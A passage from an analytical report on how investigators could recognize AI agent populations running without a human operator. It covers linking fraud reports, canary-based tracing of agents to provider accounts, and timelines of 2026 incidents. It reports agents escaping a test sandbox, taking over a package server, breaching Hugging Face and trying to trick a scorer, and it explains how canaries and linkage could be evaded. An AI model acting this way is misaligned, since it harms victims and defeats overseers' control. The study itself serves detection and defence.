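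This was sensible, because many unrelated people had copies of the program. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet by early November, and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) adds that the true number of installations was probably far higher. The developer had withdrawn the program on 8 October, but copies kept circulating. If a self-sustaining population of AI agents picked up one of those copies, analysts would recognize its break-ins as the work of AI agents almost at once. They could also readily attribute the break-ins to a human attacker, and that explanation would fit most of the other cases in the file.

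In one ARTEX campaign, agents came close to funding themselves. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes records that Amazon's decoy sensors captured between 3 October and 5 November. The agents stole access keys for AI models and used them to get the computing they needed to look for more keys. Amazon called this a "self-sustaining operation" and assessed, with moderate confidence, that the activity came from separate groups linked to China. That may well be right, but as with the tool that Symantec captured, the funding loop alone can't show whether anyone is still in charge.

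The FBI asked victims of ARTEX to contact a field office or IC3. A company that AI agents had broken into would therefore report it through the same channels as a company that had paid a fake invoice. After the alert, though, staff at the field offices and IC3 would have a list of technical traces to compare the report with.

### What ties separate reports together

Analysts learn more about a sender by comparing reports than by studying one. In March 2025, for example, an elderly home buyer in Missouri followed false instructions and wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. IC3's Recovery Asset Team had the account frozen and learned that other victims had paid into it too. In April, the FBI's Portland office told the team that a city government in Oregon had lost over $6 million. The team searched its records for the receiving account, found the Missouri case, and alerted the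 banks, which made it possible to recall the money.

The account number was enough to connect two victims who had nothing else in common, but it did not identify the thief. The account's owner was a victim of another scam and had been told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. Investigators who followed the money of an agent population might likewise find a real person who had opened an account and knew nothing about whoever was giving the instructions.

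Investigators can also connect reports when several victims pay into the same cryptocurrency wallet, or when incidents involve the same servers or web domains. A single break-in at a supplier sometimes explains many incidents. In one ARTEX case, attackers who had compromised users of ConnectWise's cloud backup service tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments, and the security company Huntress found that they got into at least 162. Investigators could treat these incidents as one case because they all led back to the same service.

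Shared code and wording have also helped link incidents. Ransomware analysts group attacks by software variant, and IC3 identified 63 new variants in 2025. Language models make this harder. The FBI notes that investment scammers use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, and PromptLock generated new scripts each time, so two infections could have contained different code. The instructions given to the model would still be constant, as would the patterns of behavior produced by the model and its harness. The decoys that Pasquini and colleagues built can detect those patterns, but unrelated users of the same model and harness would also match.

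Agents could also avoid the older links by using a new account, wallet and server for every victim. But identity checks make each new account slower to open, and agents that pool their income have to bring the money together somewhere. Separate cells that never pooled anything would be harder to connect, though they would lose the advantage of sharing resources.

Even a clear link between two incidents is useless if the reports go to different places. The FBI's work on North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government, shows the advantage of a central intake. Each employer saw what looked like one bad hire, but the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) identified dozens of victim companies from the complaints. This is encouraging, because rogue agents that did freelance work under invented names would leave similar traces. However,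 the FBI already knew about the scheme and had published a warning about one form of it in January 2025. Its analysts were looking for more examples of a known pattern, which is easier than noticing a new one.

No single reporting center receives reports of every incident. IC3 took complaints from more than 200 countries in 2025, but Canada, the largest foreign source, sent only 7,479. IC3's ransomware figures leave out cases that companies reported directly to FBI field offices. Many victims report to their bank or insurer instead, or don't report at all.

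Analysts can also connect unrelated incidents. After the outages of November 2026, some people suspected a common attacker. In *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* (Sunnucks, 2026), Micah Manzano, who runs an AI software company, said such failures can coincide for a more ordinary reason. Airlines, banks and agencies depend on the same few suppliers, so one bad update can look like several separate breakdowns. Bri Frost of the security firm Cloud Range pointed out that the first public statement after an outage almost always rules out a cyberattack, usually before the investigation is over. An outage that agents did cause would therefore probably be filed at first as a technical fault, and timing alone would be a poor reason to reclassify it.

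### Does growth guarantee notice?

Misfiled reports may not matter much in the long run, because a growing population would cause more and more incidents until there were too many to miss. A simple model with invented inputs shows how far this is true.

Suppose that a population causes λ incidents a month at the start and doubles in size every d months. After t months it has caused a total of (λd / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1) incidents. Someone flags each incident as possible work of unattended agents with probability q, and recognition comes when k flagged reports have reached the same analysts. Setting q times the total equal to k and solving for t gives

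t = d · log₂(1 + k·ln 2 / (qλd)).

With 100 incidents a month at the start and 20 flagged reports needed, the results are as follows.

| Chance of a flag (q) | Doubling time (d) | Time to recognition (t) | Growth by then | Incidents by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 month | 3.9 months | 15-fold | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 month | 7.1 months | 140-fold | 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 months | 10.4 months | 3-fold | 2,000 |
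| 1 in 1,000 | 6 months | 27.5 months | 24-fold | 20,000 |

The reply is right that rarer flags give a fast-growing population little extra time. If flags become ten times rarer, a population that doubles every month gains only a little over three months. But the number of incidents before recognition is k divided by q however fast the population grows, so flags that are ten times rarer mean ten times as many victims. The population also keeps growing during the delay, so it is about nine times larger when somebody recognizes it.

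Nobody knows the real value of q. In the IC3 figures, 0.5% of complaints about business email compromise referred to AI, which gives a rough estimate of 0.005. At that value, with monthly doubling, recognition takes 4.8 months and 4,000 incidents. The estimate could be too low, because many of the other 99.5% may not have involved AI, and victims would then be noticing AI more often than the figure suggests. It could also be too high, because a victim who mentions AI is not claiming that nobody was in charge, and because many victims never file a complaint. If only one in ten filed one, q would fall to 0.0005, and recognition would take 8.1 months and 40,000 incidents.

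The model optimistically assumes that all flagged reports go to one place. If ten bodies each received a tenth of them and didn't share, q would be one-tenth as large for each body, which is enough to turn the first row of the table into the second. The model also assumes that analysts can tell the 20 relevant reports from the rest. In 2025, IC3 received about 1,860 complaints a month that referred to AI. In the second row, about ten of the flagged reports arrive in the final month, and they would stand out from the other complaints only if something linked them, such as a shared account or server.

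The recognition times depend most on the assumption of unlimited growth. If the population in the second row stopped at ten times its original size because it ran out of computing power or income, it would then produce about one flagged report a month, and recognition would take 22 months instead of seven. Recognizing a population that never grew would take more than 16 years. The argument from growth is therefore weakest for a population that earns a steady income and stays the same size.

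The model also leaves out changes in q, which would rise if analysts learned what to look for and fall if the agents became more careful. It does not include delays in reporting, the chance that defenders remove agents without recognizing them, or differences between victims. Some of these would shorten the time and others would lengthen it, so the months in the table are not a forecast.

A better version of the reply is that a large enough fraud attracts investigators whether or not anyone flags AI. In December 2025, Indian investigators working with the FBI dismantled a call-center network in Noida that had cheated more than 600 Americans. Complaints to IC3 had tied over $48.7 million in losses to the network, and the FBI says that total encouraged the Indian authorities to pursue it. If investigators built a similar case against a population of agents, they would seize its servers expecting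 to find a gang and would instead find language models running. They would then be close to recognizing what they were dealing with, much as the ROME team was once it opened its own logs.

Whether incidents are joined into one case depends on the links between reports. The Noida case was large because analysts could attribute hundreds of losses to one network. If a population of rogue agents used a different account and server for each victim, IC3 could receive 20,000 incidents as 20,000 separate small frauds, many of them perhaps too small for anyone to investigate. At the 2025 rate, IC3 receives that many complaints in about a week.

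## Establishing that no human is running the agents

Analysts who have linked a set of incidents into one case can try to establish whether AI agents carried out the acts, which model or account was behind the agents, and whether any human directs them. They can know one of these without knowing the next. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model was driving the agent or who was operating it, as the forensic software company Elcomsoft notes, until OpenAI came forward five days later.

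In October, about 40 agents probed the website of the research organization Epoch AI. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of the incident, Epoch could not independently confirm which model the agents used and had to rely on Trajectory Labs, the company running them in an experiment. Volunteers who searched public websites for places where rogue agents had gathered were similarly limited in what they could confirm. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the agents found earlier on an abandoned German wiki only as "believed to be OpenAI's".

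An agent's operator has been the best source on whether anyone wanted the agent to do what it did, but a self-sustaining population would have no operator. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Unlike the people targeted, AISI knew what it had asked the agents to do.

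### Why the absence of an operator is hard to prove

A login, a payment or a confession can prove that a person is in charge of the agents, but no single record can prove that nobody is, because the person might be using another channel or waiting. If a criminal writes one instruction, starts the agents and then only checks the wallet once a month, the traces are almost the same as if the criminal had died after starting them.

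Many real cases will also be partly human and partly autonomous. One expert whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed expected that a person would assign a broad task and an agent would carry it out using methods nobody had authorized. Another said machines had carried out all of his offensive work even before language models were common, so he found it hard to say where a purely human attack ends.

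Investigators start by assuming there is a person to find. Bollinger and colleagues point out that standard threat analysis methods assume a human attacker with motives and a schedule. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* argues that existing law makes the same assumption, since the legal answer is always to find whoever deployed the system. In September 2026, FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). This is a sensible use of resources as long as most cases have such a person behind them.

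Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only that opened in January 2026, is the best test so far of whether outsiders can tell directed agents from undirected ones. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, and a person who prompts an agent disturbs that rhythm. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) measured the gaps between posts for 9,838 agents and divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their mean. Li classed the 15.3% of agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% were unclear.

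Other tests gave very different results. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied two methods to the same 10,659 Moltbook agents. One flagged 8.8% of them as potentially controlled by humans, and the other flagged 20.1% as human-influenced. Its sample and definitions differ from Li's, so the three figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but an investigator would have little reason to trust any one of them.

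Li could partly check this classification after a security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, because owners then had to renew their agents' access by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if attentive people were running them. But even the agents that Li classed as autonomous had owners. Security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed. Regular timing is evidence that nobody is prompting an agent from day to day, but its owner may still be able to step in.

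### Connecting the victim's evidence to the provider's

It is easier to identify the account behind an agent, at least when the agent uses a commercial model. But the victim sees only what the agent did, and the inference provider sees only the account and its requests, so a victim's complaint doesn't give the provider an efficient way to find the right session among all those running at the same time.

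Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two halves. It relies on canaries, distinctive signals that investigators place where the agent will read them. The procedure has four steps:

1. An authority, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, receives a complaint and works out what the agent reads. It draws up a list of possible canaries, secretly picks some at random and puts them in the agent's path. If the agent answers messages, the authority can write to it. Otherwise it has to guess where the agent will go next and plant the canaries there.
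2. The authority notes when the agent read the material and asks each participating provider to search a narrow period around that time.
3. The provider counts how many of the chosen canaries appear in the input of each session from that period, and lists the sessions that reach a set threshold.
4. The provider reviews the list. It can warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the result to the authority for further investigation.

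A canary can be exact text, such as an invented reference code in a support message. An operator who expects this can have a program reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use canaries based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood combined with a certain topic. Rewording tends to preserve these, and stripping them out also removes information the agent needs for its task.

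Some agents would be easy to reach. AndreyEx reports that an "agent hotline" Epoch AI set up for the agents probing its site received 487 messages in three hours. An investigator could have put a canary in a reply.

### How well the canaries worked

The researchers tested the method on 200,000 synthetic conversations, on web pages from a public archive, and on an agent attempting fifteen hacking challenges. When nobody tried to evade the search, it found every reference code the researchers had put into a conversation and every random identifier they had planted in a server's response. Ordinary processing of web pages removed some canaries before they reached the model, but those in visible text survived more than 60% of the time even under the harshest processing.

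The table shows results for canaries of meaning and style, with five in each marked session. In the fourth column, the operator rewords everything. In the fifth, the operator knows the full list of possible canaries and rewrites each one they find, but doesn't know which five the authority chose.

| Setting | Canaries needed for a match | Found with no evasion | Found after rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
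|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting nearly defeats the search in conversations, because short messages carry each signal in only one or two places. But with nine canaries per conversation, the same attack reduced recovery only from 100% to 84.7%. The rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which would hamper a scam. An operator could instead discard every session with too many possible canaries, but in the tests this discarded between 43% and 84% of ordinary material.

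The detection rates may be somewhat too high because the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text to work with. Chocron and colleagues did not compare marked and unmarked text of equal length.

False matches are a bigger practical problem for a large provider. At a strict setting for conversations, the search found 79% of marked sessions and wrongly matched 0.2% of the others. If a million conversations were active in the period searched, that would mean about 2,000 false matches. The authority could repeat the search with new canaries and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If the errors were independent, about four false matches would remain, and the right account would match both times in 62% of cases. Exact codes avoid this problem, so they are worth trying first on agents that don't filter what they read.

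The protocol does not cover agents that run an open-weight model on hardware they control, because no provider has a log to search. It covers open-weight models that a provider hosts. Chocron and colleagues argue that this includes most capable agents, even those of criminals, who use commercial services for the same reasons as everyone else. Their argument applies less well to a self-sustaining population, which would have a strong reason to leave any provider able to close its account. The protocol also depends on providers' cooperation, and a population could choose a provider that does not cooperate.

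A successful search identifies an account, but the account holder may not be directing the agents. The holder could be a company that has lost track of its own agent, a false identity that the agent created, or the victim of a stolen access key. The search is still useful in each case because the provider can then read what the account sent to the model, which may include any instructions a person gave.

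### What a provider could see in the GTG-1002 case

The clearest published example of such logs comes from a campaign that people directed. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

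Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, sometimes performing several operations per second. But people chose the targets and persuaded Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. They also approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on it.

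These short interventions firmly established that a human was running the agents. The victims would have had much less evidence, since they experienced the attack but didn't see the approvals. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that outside experts doubted the 80% to 90% figure. If they are right, people did more of the work than Anthropic thought, which strengthens the case that a human was in charge.

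It is less certain who those people worked for. Anthropic's report says that the Chinese state sponsored the group but does not give the evidence. The entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, describes only a "likely China nexus".

A log without such interventions would not rule out a human operator. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, so it would have missed a person who gave orders through another company's model. An operator could also write the approvals into the software in advance, and more operators probably will as they come to trust their agents.

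An intrusion in Taiwan in July 2026 went further in that direction. AI Central's *Agents Attack* describes research by the Israeli security company Dream, which found that up to eight agents at a time had mapped 21 government systems and compromised 85 accounts over four days. After breaking into their main targets, the agents moved on without direction to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Observers suspect hackers linked to China. The best evidence of human involvement in this account is that someone had told the models that the operation was an authorized security test, but that instruction would have remained in place even if the person who wrote it had stopped running the agents.

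Companies that investigate misuse also file their cases by threat group. Malpedia, an online library of malware research, lists 37 "GTG" threat-group labels for the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. A provider that found unattended agents would probably give them such a label, at least at first, which would suggest that a group of people was behind them.

### How an agent's lineage fades

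If investigators can't find anyone currently giving an agent orders, they can try to trace its lineage back to the person who first deployed it and the developer of its model. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that this lineage always starts with humans, even when agents create other agents, because algorithms don't appear spontaneously. But the lineage may be impossible to trace. Fagan gives the example of an automated newsletter that collects its own material, signs up subscribers and pays its own bills. The newsletter would keep running even if the record of its ownership were lost.

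Investigators have a complete trail while an agent runs on its developer's machines. The trail is less complete once the agent moves to a rented server, because the cloud company knows the account but may not know where the software came from. If the agent then switches to an open-weight model, investigators may still be able to identify the model, but thousands of unrelated people have the same one. Later copies can have new accounts, instructions and software. One interviewee told Bollinger and colleagues that agents increasingly write custom infrastructure for each deployment, so two copies may share no recognizable features. Companies also delete old logs.

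Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators can trace each move to a new host back to the previous host 80% of the time. They could then follow the whole trail 33% of the time after five moves and 11% of the time after ten. So a population that has supported itself for a year would be harder to trace than one that escaped last week, even though it would be more important to recognize.

A broken trail is weaker evidence that nobody is running the agents than one might expect. Fagan warns that people may cut the link to their own agents to avoid taxes or regulation while still enjoying the benefits. An intact trail can also mislead. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns agents that other agents create without instructions, whereas Fagan would have the law assign an owner, such as the original creator or whoever first takes control of them. If courts followed Fagan,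 a population could have a legal owner who could not stop it, and an investigator who found that owner might wrongly conclude that the owner was running the agents.

Fagan also proposes bounties for people who capture harmful ownerless AI. These would give private researchers a reason to show that a population has no operator, which nobody is currently paid to do.

### When many agents are one population

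The finding that nobody is in charge applies to a particular group of agents, so investigators need to know which agents belong to it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity that the law needs. "Thin" identity connects an AI's actions to a responsible human. "Thick" identity, the only kind that remains when no responsible human exists, sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals of their own.

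In one example, a home assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a family's internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and the household ends up using a defense contractor's network without permission. One could count the assistant and its copies as one actor or eighteen, and the other companies' models as separate actors or as part of the same one.

The agents in the Hugging Face break-in raise the same difficulty. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the incident with the AI evaluation group METR, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, ITWeb reports, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, while a few refused. Some agents impersonated others, and the group began to sign messages cryptographically. But some also ended their own runs to gather information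 for the rest, according to a BBC report cited in AND Magazine's *Part 2*. An investigator could reasonably describe all this as one developer's system, 1,200 communicating agents or 700 attackers.

Shared goals would be a poor basis for the count, because investigators can't observe them. One of Bollinger's interviewees said that only behavior is detectable, and another said that scientists have not established whether AI systems have goals in the human sense. Arbel and colleagues suggest a more practical basis, shared resources, in their "resource constraint thesis". Agents need money and computing for almost any goal, so those that control a common supply have a reason to share it only with agents that have the same goal. Investigators can therefore also use the wallets and servers that link separate reports to tell which agents draw on the same supply and so belong to one population.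 Copies of the same model that share no resources are better treated as separate, even if they have a common ancestor.

Under this rule, if a population splits into 50 cells with separate finances, investigators who show that one cell has no operator have learned little about the other 49. A criminal could be running some captured copies for profit while the rest run by themselves.

### Evidence that would favor "no operator"

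Evidence is most useful when a hidden human operator would be unlikely to leave it. The weights in the table are rough judgments because nobody has a confirmed case to test them on.

| Evidence | How a hidden operator could produce it | Weight in favor of no operator |
|---|---|---|
| Activity day and night at machine speed | By leaving the agents switched on | Very low |
| Pointless or bizarre acts | By giving vague instructions | Low |
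| Income spent only on computing for many months | By being patient, or by spying rather than stealing | Moderate |
| A long provider log with no human instructions | By giving orders in advance or through another channel | Moderate |
| Agents that carry on after the arrest of their known operator | By having an accomplice take over | High |
| A developer's or former operator's records of losing control | By capturing the agents afterwards | High |

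An agent's control of its own money is limited evidence that no human is running it, because a person can keep a copy of the wallet's keys without leaving a trace. ITWeb cites possession of those keys as one requirement for a self-sovereign agent.

Bayes' rule gives a rough sense of how much such evidence can raise the probability that a population has no operator. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is without an operator than with a hidden one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 200 AI-run campaigns has no operator, so the starting odds are 1 to 199. Investigators find that nobody has withdrawn any income for a year (ratio 5), that the provider's log contains no human instructions (ratio 10), and that the agents recover from a disruption without any sign of human help (ratio 3). Together these findings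 multiply the odds by 150, which raises the probability to 43%.

Even that probability is too high if the three observations have a common cause. A careful operator trying to stay hidden would tend to produce all three. If their combined ratio were 20 instead of 150, the probability would be only 9%. If investigators then obtained a developer's records of the agents leaving its control, and those records had a ratio of 50, the probability would rise to 83%. Traces of the agents' behavior can justify serious suspicion, but a confident finding will probably require someone to say where the agents came from and how control of them ended.

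The starting odds matter just as much, and they would change after the first confirmed case. If one campaign in 20 had no operator, the three observations would put the probability of no operator at 51%, even with the lower combined ratio of 20.

Criminals may also learn to fake evidence that no human is running their agents. Some legal experts told the Los Angeles Times that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden if an AI had acted autonomously and nobody had designed it to break into networks. A criminal whose agents were discovered would therefore benefit if investigators believed the agents had acted alone. Such a person could easily delete old instructions or let the agents run all night. A thief would be much less willing to leave the income untouched for years, but a government that wanted intelligence rather than money could easily do so.

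## How long it took to recognize the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, several organizations had to work out that AI agents were behind an incident. The time they took is the best available evidence on recognition lag, the time between an agent's first harmful or unauthorized act and someone recognizing that an AI agent did it, although no investigator has yet had to prove that a group of agents has no operator. The Hugging Face break-in is the best documented case because the victim and the agents' operator both published detailed timelines.

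### Warning signs inside OpenAI

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the agents' behavior back to the spring. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. On 13 May, another agent in the same experiment looked for the file on Hugging Face, using a user's access token already exposed online.

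By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the package server. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and found that they were using the package server to communicate and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

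The agents then kept the server so busy that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it on 26 June. They took the server offline, canceled the agents' passwords and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again and built a new message board.

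On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that AI agents were behind the scanning but underestimated how much this mattered, so the failure was one of prioritization rather than recognition. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents was significant. OpenAI builds such agents, had these agents' logs and could switch them off.

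The test itself may have made the alert seem less serious. Staff expect hacking during a hacking test, so they could easily take a network scan for a normal part of the test. OpenAI has since concluded that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and is writing rules for when staff must escalate it.

### The break-in and two separate investigations

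Published dates for the attack differ because sources count from different events. Fortune (2026) follows Hugging Face's reconstruction and gives 9–13 July, which includes the agents' preparations on other people's computers. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own systems to 11–13 July. The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and their last known action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, so they were inside for just under two and a half days.

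Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system that had driven it "end to end". The company had reported the case to law enforcement and assumed that an attacker was behind the agents. It was unsure whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. Outsiders had recognized within days that AI agents were involved, but nobody had yet publicly suggested that the attack might have happened without anyone ordering it.

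OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, but its timeline comes from a conference talk, and OpenAI's later report gives the 17th.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving the package server. Staff linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They still had no reason to suspect that Hugging Face was involved. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords while responding to the break-in, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package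 server. The two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

New activity triggered the alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have gone on thinking of itself as a possible victim. But Hugging Face had the name of OpenAI's server in its evidence and might have traced the agents on its own. The shared passwords and account connected a victim to the agents' operator, much as a shared account number connected two victims in the joined fraud reports at the FBI.

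Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognized its own agent. OpenAI (2026) said in its July announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could take it to mean that OpenAI caught its agents during the attack.

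Finding out why the agents had done it took longer. Both companies initially thought the agents wanted the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That finding came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in, and the investigators needed the agents' written reasoning to reach it.

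### Why Hugging Face recognized an AI agent within days

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort the alerts from its security systems, and credits this triage with connecting the signals that exposed the break-in. Staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 actions to reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. This took hours rather than the usual days.

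The amount of activity was a clue that an AI agent was involved. The full reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in 108 hours, or roughly 160 an hour, and Fortune reports that most of them failed. They came from many short-lived computing environments, and the software behind them looked like a framework for security research. A security practitioner argued in SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that the speed and autonomy were new but the techniques were not. A defender who looked only at the techniques could have mistaken the case for an ordinary intrusion.

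Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' own logs, which few victims get. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later account, in which staff found the logs while fighting the intrusion, on an outside computer that the agents were using as a base. Staff could match the agents' commands to the effects on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, which meant sending them large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The models included Claude Opus and Claude Fable, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept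 the stolen passwords from leaving the company. It did not see the episode as an argument against safeguards, but it advised other defenders to have an open-weight model ready to run themselves before an incident. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a program that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models.

A packaging supplier or a small-town government would have had no such model ready and probably nobody to run it. The safeguards on commercial models could add days to such a victim's analysis, or the victim could give up on the analysis and just restore its systems.

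Even Hugging Face could have recognized the attack sooner. According to noze, several of its security systems produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority for anyone to connect them at the time. The heaviest activity fell on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

The agents' speed helped Hugging Face recognize that the intruder was a machine, but agents with more time could work more slowly. At a hundredth of the rate, they would have taken fewer than 40 actions a day and needed about 15 months to complete the same number. Slower agents would run other risks, since a password may expire or someone may fix the weakness, but they would not produce the high volume of activity that pointed to a machine.

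### Cases that surfaced later

The 13 May incident turned out to be larger than OpenAI's report suggested. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts that day and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that he and others thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no sign that the agents had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately notified Hugging Face about the newly found activity.

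Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught this behavior in May. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found that the May probing was part of the July operation, according to 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), a Chinese report on the discovery. The argument is plausible even if the two events were unconnected, because an investigation in May could have led OpenAI to close the route its agents were using to reach the internet.

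Outsiders also found the agents' activity on the abandoned German wiki and on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI's employees realized their own AI was responsible for the RubyGems activity only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. OpenAI had the logs, but its employees may not have read the relevant part.

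Other operators had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Agents using Google's Gemini entered three companies in May, and agents reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, in June. Both cases became public in September. The UK's AI Security Institute had an incident in July that became public in August.

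Each lag in the table starts at the first act in the incident. Where only the months of the act and of publication are known, the table gives the longest lag those months allow. The true lag may be much shorter, because an operator can recognize its own agents well before publishing anything.

| Incident | First act | Recognized as AI agents' work | Made public | Recognition lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
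| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | 26 June | 5 July | 5 August | 9 days |
| Hugging Face break-in, recognized by the victim | 11 July | By 16 July | 16 July | At most 5 days |
| Hugging Face break-in, recognized by OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days |
| Probing of Hugging Face through users' accounts | 13 May | 7–13 September | 16 September | 117–123 days |
| AI Security Institute's test runs | July | By August | August | At most 2 months |
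| Australian Medicare portal | June | By September | September | At most 4 months |
| Anthropic's three breached organizations | April | By 30 July | 30 July | At most 4 months |
| Gemini's entry into three companies | May | By September | September | At most 5 months |

On 20 July, the day OpenAI found the connection, it told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, so notifying the victim added almost nothing to that lag. The lag for the May probing depends on what counts as recognition. If it is enough that OpenAI disclosed one agent's token use in its August report, the lag falls to at most 105 days. If the whole Hugging Face affair is counted from that token use rather than from the break-in, OpenAI took 68 days to find out that its agents were attacking other companies.

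The incidents in the table that were recognized quickly did conspicuous damage, such as an outage or a break-in at an AI research company. The probing in May broke nothing and was discovered only after about four months.

### How far the lags apply to agents without an operator

All these agents had an owner who held logs and could stop them, and the owners themselves discovered much of what the agents had done. After July, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs for signs of similar behavior. It found that agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests, and it notified the services. In two of the four accounts, the agents had only read data, which leaves an account holder little to notice. Those account holders might never have known if the agents had had no owner.

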